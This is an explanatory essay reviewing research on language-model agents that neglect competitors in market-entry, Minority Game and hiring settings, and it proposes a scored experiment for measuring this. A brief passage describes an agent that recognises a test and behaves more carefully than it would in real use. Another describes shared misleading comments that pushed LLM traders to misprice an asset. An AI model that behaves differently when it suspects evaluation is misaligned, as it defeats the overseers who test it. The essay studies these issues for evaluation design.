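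When only k of the N agents run the same model and the others choose independently, the expression in brackets becomes 1 + k(k − 1)ρ/N. The extra variance therefore grows roughly with the square of the share of agents running that model. In the table, h is again the amount each additional entrant takes from every other entrant.

| Adoption share | Rounds with more than 55 entrants | Average combined payoff compared with staying out |
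|---|---|---|
| 0% | 14% | +225h |
| 20% | 21% | +204h |
| 50% | 33% | +90h |
| 100% | 41% | −320h |

Rounds with few entrants don't make up for the losses in crowded rounds, because in a crowded round more agents enter and each loses more. The first 20 copies of the model cause little loss, and most of the loss comes after half of the agents have adopted it.

Correlation also means that an agent should expect more rivals to enter when it enters itself. If one agent enters, the probability that any particular rival does too is p + ρ(1 − p), or 0.61 when all 100 agents run the same model. An entrant therefore faces about 60 rivals on average, although only about 50 agents enter in an average round. An agent that correctly believes each rival enters half the time, but treats their choices as independent of its own, expects to gain 4.5h by entering but loses 6.4h on average. The mistake resembles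 the winner's curse, except that the agent overlooks what its own decision to enter, rather than winning, implies about the others.

### A risk that more agents cannot dilute

Ordinarily, mistakes matter less in a large group because they partly cancel out. Ross, So and colleagues (2026), in *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems*, explain why this stops working when the mistakes are correlated. If each agent's error has variance σ² and the average correlation between two agents' errors is ρ, the variance of the group's average error is

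(1 − ρ)σ²/N + ρσ²

Adding agents shrinks the first term but not the second, ρσ², so the total never falls below ρσ². For example, suppose 10,000 agents each enter a market with probability 0.5, and the market has room for 5,500. They will almost never overcrowd it if their decisions are independent, but they will about 42% of the time if the correlation between their decisions is 0.22.

Ross and colleagues measured correlation by giving seven models 64 trading scenarios, which varied the gap between an asset's price and its true value, the recent price trend, volatility and analysts' views. For each model, they estimated how strongly its trades responded to the price gap and removed that response, since it pushes the price toward the true value. They then compared the rest of the models' trading for all 21 pairs.

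Pairs of more capable models were more strongly correlated, with capability measured by general knowledge tests or users' ratings, not by trading skill. Even a very large mix of such models would cancel out only about half the variance of a single model. Whether two models came from the same developer made no detectable difference, and Ross and colleagues conclude that using models from more companies would not solve the main problem.

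Seven models are too few to support that conclusion. Only a few of the 21 pairs shared a developer, and the pairs are not independent evidence because each model appears in six of them. The measure also counts sensible agreement as correlation, such as when two good models both buy because analysts are optimistic and the analysts are right. Ross and colleagues averaged each model's five answers to every scenario, which removed much of the randomness that would make individual agents differ.

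### Agreement helps when the shared information is right

The same study simulated a market in which one asset's true value jumped from 100 to 120 and later fell to 90. Language model agents traded alongside "noise traders", programs that bought and sold at random. Each run used copies of one model. As more copies replaced noise traders, the price stayed closer to the true value. When all the traders were language models, the average gap between price and true value was 1.33 for Gemini 2.0 Flash Lite, 1.69 for Claude Haiku 4.5 and 2.10 for Claude Sonnet 4.6. Sonnet, the most capable of the three, had the largest gap because it traded most cautiously.

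Ross and colleagues then gave every agent eight comments per round, all claiming that the displayed fair value was 25% to 30% too high. In a market of only language models, the price gap grew to five to seven times the gap with noise traders alone. Sonnet traded in the right direction only 42% of the time, compared with 100% when the comments were mixed and generic.

The comments also told agents to trade on the lower estimate, so the agents were partly following instructions. Noise traders ignored all information, so the comments couldn't mislead them. The experiment shows how much damage a convincing shared falsehood can do, but it doesn't measure how often one would arise. Using different models might not have helped, since every agent read the same comments.

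These were trading decisions, and agreement is more useful in trading than in market entry. When traders all notice that an asset is underpriced, their buying pushes the price up, which gives them a reason to stop buying. Firms that all correctly notice an empty market and enter at the same time don't learn that the market is crowded until they have paid to enter.

### The stronger model's edge

In *Crowded at the Frontier*, Chong, Khor and Ismady (2026) directly tested how a stronger model's advantage changes as more competitors adopt it. They used the Minority Game, a simplified relative of the El Farol bar problem. An odd number of players choose side A or side B at the same time. Players on the less crowded side gain a point and the others lose one. Each side is like a market that is profitable only while fewer than half of the players are in it. But players can't stay out, so the game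 tests which market agents choose, not whether they enter one.

Their theory has two groups. Weaker agents lean slightly towards one side, choosing it with probability ½ + ε. Stronger agents detect the lean and choose the other side with probability q. If the stronger agents make up a share f of the population, the two groups' pulls balance when

2ε(1 − f) = (2q − 1)f

and solving for f gives the threshold share

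f* = 2ε/(2ε + 2q − 1)

Suppose there are 100 agents, ε is 0.1 and q is 0.8, so f* is 0.25. With 10 stronger agents, the 90 weaker ones split 54 to 36 on average. Eight of the stronger agents join the smaller side, which brings it to 44, so they win. With 40 stronger agents, the 60 weaker ones split 36 to 24 on average, and 32 of the stronger agents join the side with 24. That brings it to 56, so they lose.

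Chong and colleagues compare two possibilities beyond the threshold. In the herding prediction, the stronger agents keep following the same rule, and in a large population their advantage of 2q − 1 + 2ε becomes a disadvantage of the same size. In the sharing prediction, they divide themselves between the sides as well as possible and keep an advantage of 2ε/f. With 40 stronger agents in the example, 26 would take the smaller side and win, while 14 would take the larger side and lose. The sharing formula doesn't contain q, so once the stronger agents can fill the smaller side, reading the crowd even better doesn't increase their advantage.

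### Eleven agents in the Minority Game

The pilot experiment had 11 agents, some running Gemini 3.1 Pro and the rest the smaller Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite. Each agent saw the winning sides of the last three rounds and its own choices and scores, but not which models the others were running. Each run lasted 100 rounds, and Chong and colleagues analysed the last 50. The table shows how many more points per round the Pro agents earned than the Flash-Lite agents. The last column assumes that the Pro agents follow a shared rule that is unrelated to which side the crowd favours.

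| Pro agents | Share | Measured edge | Herding prediction | Sharing prediction | Any shared rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.09 | +0.11 | +0.10 | +0.10 | +0.01 |
| 2 | 0.18 | −0.02 | +0.02 | +0.23 | −0.05 |
| 3 | 0.27 | −0.04 | −0.06 | +0.21 | −0.11 |
| 6 | 0.55 | −0.33 | −0.30 | +0.36 | −0.28 |

The results clearly favour herding over sharing. The edge disappeared at a share of about 0.13, close to the 0.14 that the formula predicts from the agents' measured behaviour, though the uncertainty in that prediction spans 0.07 to 0.25. Pro agents' actions had a correlation of 0.22 to 0.25 in the mixed groups. A group of 11 Pro agents lost an average of 0.40 points per agent per round, compared with 0.26 for 11 Flash-Lite agents and the roughly 0.25 that 11 players tossing coins would lose.

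The Flash-Lite agents were also copies of one model, but the correlation between them was close to zero, so running the same model doesn't always make agents act alike. The difference between the two models fits the finding by Ross and colleagues that correlation rises with capability, although two models are too few to establish a trend.

It is less clear that Pro ever had an edge to lose. Six agents are a majority of 11, so if they tend to choose together they will lose together, whatever rule they follow. The last column shows that almost the whole loss at six agents could arise even if Pro agents could not predict the crowd's choice. The best evidence that they could is the lone Pro agent's edge of 0.11, but its standard error is 0.13, so it could easily be chance. Pro agents chose against the crowd's lean 54% of the time, about midway between the 50% expected from an unrelated rule and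 the 60% expected from herding. The Flash-Lite agents' lean was barely detectable.

The pilot also had only two or three runs without random numbers for each number of Pro agents. The two runs with six Pro agents gave −0.25 and −0.41. Both results are worse than Flash-Lite's, but separating the effect of a stronger model from that of any large group of similar agents would require a larger study with several models.

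### A random number that most choices ignored

In another version of the pilot, every agent received a private random number between 0 and 1 each round, which it could use or ignore. The correlation between Pro agents fell from 0.24 to 0.01 in groups with two of them and from 0.25 to 0.09 in the one run with six, but hardly changed in groups with three. Pro did not regain an advantage. The lone Pro agent went from doing 0.11 better than its opponents to doing 0.04 worse, and the six Pro agents still did 0.24 worse than theirs.

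The agents mostly didn't use the number to decide. Pro's choices matched the rule of choosing A whenever the number was below one half in 58% of cases, when chance would give 50%. This implies that the number determined about a sixth of its choices. Flash-Lite mentioned the number in 88% of its explanations, but its choices matched the rule only 52% of the time.

According to the theory, the right amount of randomness depends on the adoption share. Beyond the threshold, stronger agents keep an advantage only if each replaces its choice with a coin toss more often than

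1 − 2ε(1 − f)/((2q − 1)f)

With the pilot's estimates of ε and q, six Pro agents out of 11 would need to do this about 86% of the time, whereas a lone agent should never do it. An agent that doesn't know how many competitors share its model can't tell which situation it is in. As the adoption share approaches 100%, the agents have to ignore the model's advice almost completely, and the most they can earn from the model's superiority approaches zero.

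### Why competitors adopt the same model anyway

A competitor may be right to choose the popular model even if everyone would be better off with more variety. *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* (Kleinberg and Raghavan, 2021) proved that this can happen in hiring. "Algorithmic monoculture" means that many decision-makers rely on the same algorithm. In the paper's model, two firms each hire one person from the same pool of applicants. Each firm can rank the applicants itself or use a shared algorithm that is more accurate. The firms then hire in random order, each taking the highest-ranked applicant still available.

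A better algorithm can lead to worse hiring. Suppose there are three applicants and only one is good. A firm's own ranking places the good applicant first 50% of the time, second 30% and last 20%. The algorithm places the same applicant first 55% of the time, second 25% and last 20%.

| Rankings the firms use | Each firm's chance of hiring the good applicant | Chance that either firm does |
|---|---|---|
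| Both use their own | 41.3% | 82.5% |
| One uses the algorithm | 44.4% with the algorithm, 39.6% without | 84.0% |
| Both use the algorithm | 40.0% | 80.0% |

Each firm does better with the algorithm whatever the other does, so both adopt it, and both end up worse off than if neither had. The loss comes from cases where the firm that hires first picks a poor applicant. The second firm then finds the good applicant 65% of the time if it uses its own ranking, but only 56% of the time if it uses the algorithm, because it is relying on the same ranking that led to the first firm's mistake. Ballestero and colleagues also show that two firms can make worse hires when their AI screeners rely on the same information.

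Neither firm in this example neglects its rival, and the loss is small. In *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture*, Kleinberg, Sinanaj and Tardos (2026) prove a limit on this loss. For any number of firms, the best possible choice of rankings is at most twice as good as what self-interested firms achieve, as long as each ranking is more likely to order any two applicants correctly than incorrectly. If rankings can violate that condition to any degree, the loss can be arbitrarily large.

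Hedden and Raghavan (2026), in *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics*, add that monoculture needn't leave more people without jobs. If the number of jobs is fixed, the same number of applicants go unhired whether firms use one algorithm or many, because an applicant whom one firm passes over can be the next firm's first choice. But they acknowledge that hiring can fail when firms pursue the same candidates at once.

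That exception matters for market entry because competitors often commit before they can see what others chose. *Strategic Hiring under Algorithmic Monoculture* (Baek, Bastani and Chen, 2025) studies firms that share an algorithm and simultaneously choose whom to interview. Suppose two firms can each interview one applicant, and the algorithm gives one applicant a 90% chance of passing and another a 60% chance. If both firms interview the stronger applicant, who passes or fails with both, each has a 45% chance of making a hire. A firm that considers its rival will interview the weaker applicant instead, which gives it a 60% chance and raises the expected total number of hires from 0.9 to 1.5.

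The gain from taking rivals into account is much larger when there are many firms with few interviews each. Baek and colleagues show that as the number of interviews per firm shrinks, firms that consider their rivals make up to N times as many hires as firms that all pursue the highest scores, where N is the number of firms. They also do almost as well as if a central planner had assigned the interviews. This theoretical result about competition neglect suggests that a shared model is much less harmful when its users respond to one another.

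Responding well to competition is difficult. Some firm has to interview the weaker applicant. The firms in the model can settle which one by choosing in turn, but copies of the same language model can't do this when they decide simultaneously. A firm also can't easily learn from its own results how much competition it faces. In a simple version with two groups of applicants, it might need hundreds of observations to discover which group was the better choice. Baek and colleagues therefore recommend that hiring platforms show how many firms are pursuing each candidate. Showing carriers' remaining capacity similarly reduced crowding in the freight simulation.

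### The cost of too many entrants

Excess entry can use up the whole value of a fixed prize even when no competitor makes a mistake. Suppose a contest has a prize of 100, entry costs 5, and all entrants are equally likely to win. With n entrants, each expects to earn 100/n − 5. This falls to zero at 20 entrants, who together spend 100 to win 100.

If the entry cost falls to 0.5, 200 contestants enter and again spend 100 in total. The lower cost alone produces this tenfold increase in entrants, so the increase is not evidence that they neglect competitors.

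Now suppose each contestant believes its chance of winning is twice what it really is. If entry costs 5, entering looks worthwhile until there are 40 entrants. Together they spend 200, for a net loss of 100.

| Entry cost | Belief about own chance | Entrants | Combined profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | Correct | 20 | 0 |
| 0.5 | Correct | 200 | 0 |
| 5 | Twice the true chance | 40 | −100 |
| 0.5 | Twice the true chance | 400 | −100 |

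More generally, if contestants overestimate their chance of winning by a factor of b, the prize is V and entry costs k, then bV/k of them enter and together lose (b − 1)V. The combined loss doesn't depend on the entry cost, because when entry is cheaper, the same overconfidence leads more contestants to enter but each loses less. An investigator who knows only the number of entrants can't tell whether overconfidence or a low entry cost attracted them, and also needs to know what they spent or believed.

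Correlation does less harm in this contest than in the market-entry game. Each additional entrant adds 5 to the group's costs and leaves the prize unchanged, so the group's average cost depends only on the average number of entrants. Correlation hurts the group only if it sometimes leads nobody to enter, leaving the prize unclaimed. If 40 agents each enter with probability 0.5 and choose independently, the group breaks even on average. If a single coin toss decides for all of them, the group loses 100 when they all enter and gets nothing when they all stay out, for an average loss of 50.

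People outside the contest may also bear a cost. If the organiser spends 1 on judging each entry, a fall in the entry cost from 5 to 0.5 raises the number of entries, and therefore the judging bill, from 20 to 200, although the contestants do no worse.

### Applications for European research fellowships

The European Union's Marie Skłodowska-Curie postdoctoral fellowships resemble this contest. Applications rose from 10,360 in 2024 to 17,066 in 2025 (Marie Skłodowska-Curie Actions, *MSCA Postdoctoral Fellowships 2025 receives record number of 17,066 proposals*, 2025) and 21,627 in 2026 (*MSCA Postdoctoral Fellowships 2026 receives record number of 21,627 applications*, 2026). The programme funded 1,610 researchers from the 2025 round, a success rate of 9.6% (*MSCA awards €404.3 million to postdoctoral researchers*, 2026).

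Under the formula for correctly informed contestants, halving the cost of applying doubles the number of applicants if the total prize stays the same. AI tools may well have reduced the cost by that much. In Times Higher Education's *New AI agents pose ‘existential threat’ to how grants are awarded*, the neuroscientist Geraint Rees of University College London argues that agents able to write and submit proposals reduce the cost of one more application to zero. Applications to 12 research funders around the world rose by an average of 57% between 2022, when ChatGPT appeared, and 2025, according to an analysis by Rees and James Wilsdon described in Times Higher Education's *Research funders ‘flooded with AI-assisted applications’* (2026). Applications for the Marie Curie fellowships rose by 142%.

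Rees and Wilsdon say it isn't yet possible to determine how much of the rise AI caused. The increase in fellowship applications has another likely cause. Science|Business' *Success rates for Marie Skłodowska-Curie Actions are set to dip below 10%* attributes the 2025 increase to a European campaign to attract foreign researchers while the United States was cutting science and tightening immigration rules. In the formula's terms, the campaign and the American cuts made the prize more valuable to more people, which would increase applications even if they were no easier to write.

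The total prize also grew. The programme first expected to fund about 1,600 projects from the 2026 round with €399 million, but the European Commission later raised the budget to €434 million, as The Brussels Times' *700 researchers get €210m in extra EU funding* (2026) reports. At the same average award, the larger budget would fund about 8% of applicants.

Applying with those odds is not obviously a mistake. An award averages about €250,000, so an 8% chance of one is worth about €20,000 in expected funding. Most of that money would pay for future work, so the chance is worth less than €20,000 to the applicant, but it could still justify weeks of writing. To establish competition neglect, researchers would need to know what success rate applicants expected. People, not agents, appear to have made most of these entry decisions, so the case shows how easier entry can draw more applicants to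 a contest, but not whether language models overlook their rivals.

The burden on reviewers is clearer, since they had to assess 16,836 eligible applications for about 1,600 awards in 2025. Rees and Wilsdon also report that only 5% of applications fell below the quality threshold for further consideration that year, down from 20% in 2018. They warn that reviewers may have to choose almost arbitrarily among good proposals.

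### When free entry harms society

Mankiw and Whinston (1986), in *Free entry and social inefficiency*, worked out when markets attract more firms than is best for society, counting customers as well as firms. Their explanation depends on what they call business stealing, where a new firm's profit comes partly from sales that existing firms would otherwise have made. Society gains little when those sales move to a different seller, but it has to pay for another factory or shop.

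When all firms sell the same product at prices above the cost of making one more unit, business stealing leads to too much entry, apart from a possible shortfall of one firm because firms come in whole numbers. In a Cournot market with a straight-line demand curve, the number of firms that enter, E, and the best number, B, satisfy

(E + 1)² = (B + 1)³

Under free entry, seven firms enter when three would be best, and 26 enter when eight would be best. The harm shrinks as the best number of firms rises, even though the number of surplus firms grows. Free entry wastes 7.8% of the market's potential value in the first case and 3.8% in the second.

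Agents that underestimate their rivals would add to this excess, which arises even when firms forecast perfectly.

Cheaper entry usually solves this problem eventually. As the cost of setting up a firm approaches zero, the number of surplus firms can grow without limit, but the total waste disappears as long as competition drives prices down to costs. If the firms keep prices high together, new firms keep entering for a share of the monopoly profit until set-up costs use up all of it, and the loss approaches half of the market's potential value. Cheap entry combined with high prices is a real possibility for language model agents, because they are cheap to start and copies of some models kept prices well above the competitive level in simulated markets.

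More entry can also be good for society when firms sell different products. A new firm that adds variety creates benefits for customers that it can't fully capture in its prices, so too few firms may enter. Mankiw and Whinston show that there can be too many or too few firms, depending on how much customers value variety.

In *AI and the Quantity and Quality of Creative Products*, Reimers and Waldfogel report that language models tripled the number of new books released between 2022 and 2025. More than half of the 2025 releases contained AI-written material, and average quality, measured by how much people used the books, declined. Yet they estimate that AI books raised the total benefit to readers by 7% in 2025, because the new releases included more books of modest quality that some people wanted. That estimate covers only readers, and human authors may have lost sales to AI books.

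## How to test an agent for neglect of rivals

No experiment described so far can distinguish all four errors. A better test could adapt the contest from *Overconfidence and Excess Entry*, in which people chose whether to compete for a limited number of paid places. The version below is a proposal, and the results in its worked example are invented.

### A contest for agents

Twelve agents each have $10 and decide at the same moment whether to enter. The four highest-ranked entrants gain $12.50 each and the other entrants lose their $10. Agents that stay out keep theirs. The original prizes were larger for higher ranks, but equal prizes make the scoring simpler, because the value of entering then depends only on the chance of winning a paid place. If that chance is w, the average profit from entering is

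12.5w − 10(1 − w) = 22.5w − 10

which is positive when w is above 44%.

The number of agents, N, and the number of paid places, c, should vary, with the winners always sharing $50. If all agents are equally skilled, the probability of entering in the symmetric equilibrium is almost exactly

(c + 5)/N

With four paid places, this is 75% for 12 agents and 37.5% for 24. Agents that allow for their rivals should therefore enter about half as often when N doubles, while agents that ignore them will enter just as often. This comparison requires no forecasts, so it is a useful check on the more detailed scoring.

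The other conditions each help to identify a particular error.

| What changes | Conditions | What the comparison tests |
|---|---|---|
| How entrants are ranked | By lottery, or by their scores on a task | Overplacement, with the same attitude to risk in both |
| How rivals are chosen | At random, or because they volunteered for a contest of skill | Reference-group neglect |
| Who the rivals are | People, other models, or copies of the agent | Whether the agent adjusts to its rivals |
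| The task | Easy or hard | Whether the agent mistakes an easy task for an advantage |

The agents need to differ in skill, which an experimenter can arrange by using several models or by giving them different amounts of time to reason. Every agent should do the task after choosing, even if it stayed out, so that the experimenter can calculate how it would have ranked against any group of rivals. The experiment needs more than one kind of task, since Danková and Servátka got different results from self-selection when they replaced a quiz with adding numbers.

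The descriptions of rivals must be true, because the score depends on what those rivals do. Using recorded human choices would make the condition with people cheaper to run. *Computational Rationalization* (2013) describes one such set, from a competition to predict human behaviour in a market-entry game with four players and fifty rounds. That game did not involve skill, so the contest of skill would need new recordings.

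### Two forecasts before each choice

Before choosing, the agent answers two questions:

1. How likely is each possible number of other entrants?
2. For each of those numbers, how likely is the agent to win a paid place if it enters?

The second question measures the agent's beliefs about its rank separately from its beliefs about the number of rivals. An agent might correctly expect nine rivals but overrate its chance against them, or it might correctly judge its chance against nine rivals but expect only six.

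People can answer questions like these. In the number-guessing experiment reported in *Humans expect rationality and cooperation from LLM opponents in strategic games* (2025), participants forecast the others' choices by placing 17 tokens, one for each other person in the session, into 20 bins. The researchers then checked whether each participant's own choice was the best response to that forecast.

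In rounds ranked by lottery, the second question has a known answer. If ten agents enter for four places, each has a 40% chance of getting one. An agent that gives a higher figure has made an arithmetic mistake, and the experimenter should allow for similar mistakes before attributing errors in the skill rounds to overplacement.

### The scoring rule

The experimenter scores each choice as follows.

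1. Calculate the *stated payoff*, the average profit from entering if both of the agent's forecasts are right. This means working out 22.5w − 10 for each possible number of rivals and weighting the results by the agent's own probabilities.
2. Calculate the *true payoff* in the same way, using how often each number of rivals really entered and how often the agent would have won a place against them.
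3. Compare both with the agent's choice, using the table below.
4. If the agent made a belief error, replace its forecast of the number with the true frequencies and see how much the payoff changes. Do the same for its forecast of its rank. The effect of each correction depends on which comes first, so average over both orders.
5. Compare the agent's errors about its rank against random and self-selected rivals. An error that appears against random rivals is overplacement, and any additional error against self-selected rivals is reference-group neglect.

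| Stated payoff | True payoff | If the agent enters | If the agent stays out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positive | Positive | Correct | Failure to act on beliefs |
| Positive | Negative | Belief error | Failure to act on beliefs, with a lucky result |
| Negative | Positive | Failure to act on beliefs, with a lucky result | Belief error |
| Negative | Negative | Failure to act on beliefs | Correct |

A cautious agent may turn down a small positive payoff even when it has taken its rivals into account. The lottery rounds show how much profit the agent requires before it will enter, and the experimenter can use that amount, instead of zero, as the threshold for judging its choices. Choices near the threshold provide little evidence of neglect, since entering and staying out are almost equally good for the agent.

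### A worked case

Suppose an agent expects seven rivals, gives itself a 60% chance of a paid place against them, and enters. Nine rivals enter on average, and the agent's true chance against nine is 36%. To simplify the arithmetic, the table uses a single number of rivals instead of a probability for each possible number.

| Number of rivals | Using the agent's own estimate of its chance | Using its true chance |
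|---|---|---|
| Seven, as it expected | 60%, worth +$3.50 | 45%, worth +$0.13 |
| Nine, as really happened | 50%, worth +$1.25 | 36%, worth −$1.90 |

The stated payoff is positive and the true payoff is negative, so this is a belief error. The agent overestimated the value of entering by $5.40. Correcting the number of rivals removes $2.25 of that if done before correcting the agent's beliefs about its rank, and about $2.03 if done after, for an average of $2.14. The remaining $3.26 comes from the beliefs about rank.

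Those rivals had all volunteered for a contest of skill. The agent also gives itself a 50% chance against nine rivals drawn at random, when its true chance is 42%. So 8 points of its 14-point error against the volunteers are overplacement, and the other 6 are reference-group neglect. Dividing the $3.26 in the same proportion attributes $1.86 to overplacement and $1.40 to reference-group neglect, in addition to the $2.14 from expecting too few rivals.

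Correcting the number alone would not have kept this agent out, because entering would still have seemed worth $1.25. Correcting its rank alone would not have kept it out either, though the payoff would then have been close to zero.

If the agent had given itself only a 40% chance against seven rivals, its stated payoff would have been −$1. If it had entered anyway, it would have failed to act on its beliefs, and better forecasts would not have helped.

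### Measuring the fourth error

The remaining error, making the same choice as one's copies, doesn't show up in these payoffs. As in the fixed-prize contest, average profit depends only on average entry, as long as at least four agents enter.

The experimenter can detect this error by giving groups of copies many versions of the contest, with the same N, c and task but different stories or layouts. Suppose that all twelve copies always enter in half of the versions, and each enters with probability 0.5 in the other half. Average entry is nine, the same as in equilibrium. A copy that always expects 8.25 rivals is right on average, but it faces 11 in half of the versions and an average of 5.5 in the other half.

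If copies choose independently within each version, their action correlation is the variance of the entry probability across versions divided by p(1 − p), where p is the average entry probability. Here that is 0.0625/0.1875, or one third. An action correlation well above zero is evidence of the fourth error only because the versions don't differ in any relevant way. If they differed in the number of paid places, a high correlation could just mean that copies sensibly enter more often when there are more of them.

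If every copy enters every time, a correlation can't be calculated because their decisions don't vary. The agreement rate is then 100%, compared with 62.5% for copies that enter independently with the equilibrium probability of 0.75.

The agents should keep the settings they would have in real use. In a pricing experiment, *Persistent Partners Raise Prices Among Learning Agents* (2026), four copies of a small model played identically when the software always picked the most likely word, so the researchers added some randomness. In a test for neglect of rivals, adding randomness that the real product lacks would hide the behaviour the test is meant to measure.

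### Remembered games and loaded wording

An agent might do well because it remembers the answer. In *Equilibrium Residuals Expose Three Regimes of Matrix-Game Strategic Reasoning in Language Models*, Nie, Luo and colleagues (2026) tested a model that recognised familiar games. When they gave it unnamed payoff tables instead, it succeeded on 34% of games with two actions per player, 18% with three and 2% with five.

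The original entry contest is famous among economists, so a test should use a new story and different amounts of money. Zhang and Sarkar (2026), in *Level-k Distinguishable Mechanisms for Evaluating Bounded Rationality in LLMs*, went further and changed the payoffs of a well-known game about requesting money so that the published solution was no longer the best choice. *Divergent Minds, Convergent Baselines* recommends searching public training data for a new game before using it.

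The labels on the options matter too. *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?* (Sobotka, Karabag and Topcu, 2026) tested three openly available models in games with two actions, A and B. The models often chose A with a probability above 0.9 when it was the best response to what they seemed to believe about their opponent, but they were much less likely to choose B when B was the best response. They favored the label A even when it was not listed first.

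In an entry test, a model that prefers option A could seem to neglect its rivals just because "enter" was option A, so each label should stand for entering half the time. But copies in the same group should all see the same labels. Otherwise, a preference for A would lead them to choose different options and make them look better at avoiding one another than they are. Sinishaw and colleagues rotated the labels in their games and measured how much this changed each model's score.

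Each game also needs to be tested with different stories, because an agent may respond to the setting. GPT-4o, for example, treated a bar as a place to meet friends. *Divergent Minds, Convergent Baselines* suggests at least five wordings of each game.

### Forecasts that change the choice

Asking about rivals may make an agent think about them when it otherwise wouldn't. Zhang and Sarkar found that models were more accurate in trials where their reasoning mentioned that the opponent was thinking about the model's own choice. Claude Sonnet 4.6, for example, chose correctly in 40% of those trials and 19% of the others. The models weren't told when to reason this way, so the trials may also have differed in other ways. But if the reasoning itself helped, a test that always asks for forecasts will underestimate neglect.

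Some agents should therefore choose without forecasting first. If they enter more often than agents that do forecast first, they probably don't consider their rivals enough unless asked. In Cain and colleagues' experiments on people, forecasting first made practically no difference.

Unlike a person, a software agent can also be copied just before its decision. The experimenter can then ask one copy for forecasts and let the other choose undisturbed. The copies' beliefs may differ, so the comparison needs many pairs.

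Paying for accurate forecasts can cause a different problem. According to *Nondistortionary belief elicitation* (2025), Nyarko and Schotter noted in 2002 that players might coordinate on predictable choices to earn more from their forecasts. Copies of an agent can forecast one another perfectly if they always enter, so a large reward for accuracy would encourage the behaviour the test is meant to detect. It is safer to ask for honest forecasts and pay only for the contest.

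### Stated beliefs and real ones

The scoring rule assumes that agents report the beliefs they act on, which Sobotka and colleagues give reasons to doubt. They trained simple statistical models to read information about the opponent from a language model's internal activity, and these readings were usually more accurate than the beliefs the language model stated when asked. In repeated games with two actions, best responses to the readings would have earned more than the language model's own choices in about 95% of games. Best responses to its stated beliefs would also have earned more than its own choices.

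Zhang and Sarkar found a much closer match between beliefs and choices. When told how deeply an opponent reasoned, four models almost always chose the best response to what they had predicted in their written reasoning. Their mistakes came mostly from reasoning one step too few or too many. One likely cause of the difference is that Sobotka and colleagues' main prompt for these games asked for only a single letter, while Zhang and Sarkar let models reason first. The two studies also tested different models, and Sobotka and colleagues found a smaller gap between beliefs and choices in newer ones. For GPT-5.4 mini, the gap mostly disappeared in games with two actions but returned in games with three.

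Even with reasoning, models sometimes failed to act on what they had inferred about an opponent. In one set of 80 trials, they had to work out the opponent's strategy from 30 past moves. They identified it almost perfectly, but in 64 of the trials they still chose the game's default action instead of the best response.

An agent can also choose well while holding wrong beliefs about its rivals. In *Tracking Representations in LLM Reasoning Traces for Iterated Games* (2026), a model facing an opponent that played at random identified it correctly only 26% of the time, yet had an 87% chance of making the best choice, because the same safe action was best whatever it believed. An entry test has the same weakness whenever c + 5 is at least N, since entering is then right for an average agent even if everyone else enters, so the test should include few such settings.

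A better way to test whether an agent's belief about the number of rivals affects its choice is to tell some agents the true number and see whether they enter less often than agents who aren't told. If an agent forecasts too few rivals but behaves no differently once it knows the true number, the forecast probably didn't cause its decision.

### Suspicion of a test

An agent that works out the experiment's purpose may behave more carefully than it would in real use. Barkan and colleagues told the models playing software contractors to decline any contract "on which you're not confident you can succeed" and to be more judicious after failures. Those hints were reasonable in a study of learning from experience, but similar hints about rivals would give away the answer in a test of whether agents neglect them.

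To check for this, the experimenter could hide the same decision inside a longer job. For example, an agent with a budget for finding software bugs might choose among several bounty programmes, one of which has four rewards and twelve eligible hunters. If the agent enters the obvious contest less often than the disguised one, the obvious contest underestimates its neglect. The agent might still recognise the disguised contest as a test too, and equal entry rates wouldn't rule that out.

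### How many runs are enough

Copies that act alike provide less evidence than their number suggests. If n copies have an action correlation of ρ, their choices are worth about

n/(1 + (n − 1)ρ)

independent choices. In the example above, with a correlation of one third, a group of twelve copies is worth only 2.6. Estimating an entry rate of 75% to within 5 percentage points takes about 288 independent choices, or 24 groups of twelve if the copies choose independently. With this correlation it takes 112 groups, each with a different version of the contest. Repeating the same few versions would not help much.

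Few studies of language models in games come close to this. Sinishaw and colleagues ran about 53,000 tests in total but played each team game only eight or nine times. *Persistent Partners Raise Prices Among Learning Agents* describes one of its results as merely descriptive because it rests on three sets of runs. The researchers did record their predictions before starting, and anyone running an entry test should do the same.

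Faulty records can distort results as much as small samples. *Auditing Game-Theoretic Measures of Strategic Reasoning in LLMs* (2026) corrected its first release after a check of the raw responses. It warns that models with hidden reasoning may reach their output limit before they answer. If the software counts a missing answer as staying out, an agent that reached the limit while reasoning about its rivals will look cautious, so the software should record missing answers separately.

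### What existing benchmarks cover

Several existing tests contain parts of this design. Barkan and colleagues use software contracts to measure whether an agent judges its own chances well and acts on that judgment. Adding rivals who compete for each contract would turn this into an entry test. Zhang and Sarkar check an agent's choices against its beliefs about an opponent. Their results also show why relying on one game is risky, because when past moves were the only information, accuracy was between 80% and 91% in one game and below 3% in another. Sinishaw and colleagues test agents that know they are facing copies of themselves, but don't ask them to forecast what the others will do.

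Market entry has hardly been tested directly, but *Strategic Reasoning with Language Models* (2023) included a two-player game called Market Entry, with five sets of payoffs, as one of its seven types of game. The paper tested whether a prompt could teach models to search through the options and their values, so it doesn't show how often models overlook rivals when nobody tells them how to reason. The game also couldn't reveal reference-group neglect, because it had only one rival and no ranking by skill.

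*Evaluation of Agents under Simulated AI Marketplace Dynamics* (2026) proposes simulated markets in which AI agents compete for users who can switch between them. It describes competitive entry in such markets as largely unexplored and suggests using the simulation to study it. The simulation could later show whether an agent that passes the simple contest also makes good entry decisions when it has to find out for itself how many rivals it has.

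## How to train agents to account for rivals

No published study appears to have trained a language model on the market-entry game. Most of the evidence on prompts and training therefore comes from two-player games in which neither player can stay out.

### Forecast first, then decide

The simplest remedy is to instruct the agent to forecast how many others will enter before it decides. A similar prompt helped GPT-4 in a repeated game where two players gain by making the same choice but disagree about which choice is better. GPT-4's partner alternated between the two choices, and according to the survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), GPT-4 could predict this pattern when asked but didn't act on it. In *Playing repeated games with Large Language Models* (2023), GPT-4 started alternating in the sixth round when the prompt made it predict the other player's move before choosing its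 own.

Newer results are mixed. Xie, Zhao and Wilson (2026), in *Beyond Successful Play*, had models play 50 rounds of hide-and-seek against programs. In each round, both players chose one of two actions. The seeker won a point if the actions matched and lost one if they differed, and the hider's points were the reverse. In some games, the model had to describe the opponent's strategy, predict its next move and name the best reply before choosing. Against a program that models how its opponent learns, these steps raised GPT-5.4's average score by 9.0 points as hider but only 1.7 points as seeker, and the smaller gain could be chance. Against a simpler program, Qwen2.5-32B, an older open model, scored 27 to 32 points lower with these steps, although the games with and without them also differed in other ways.

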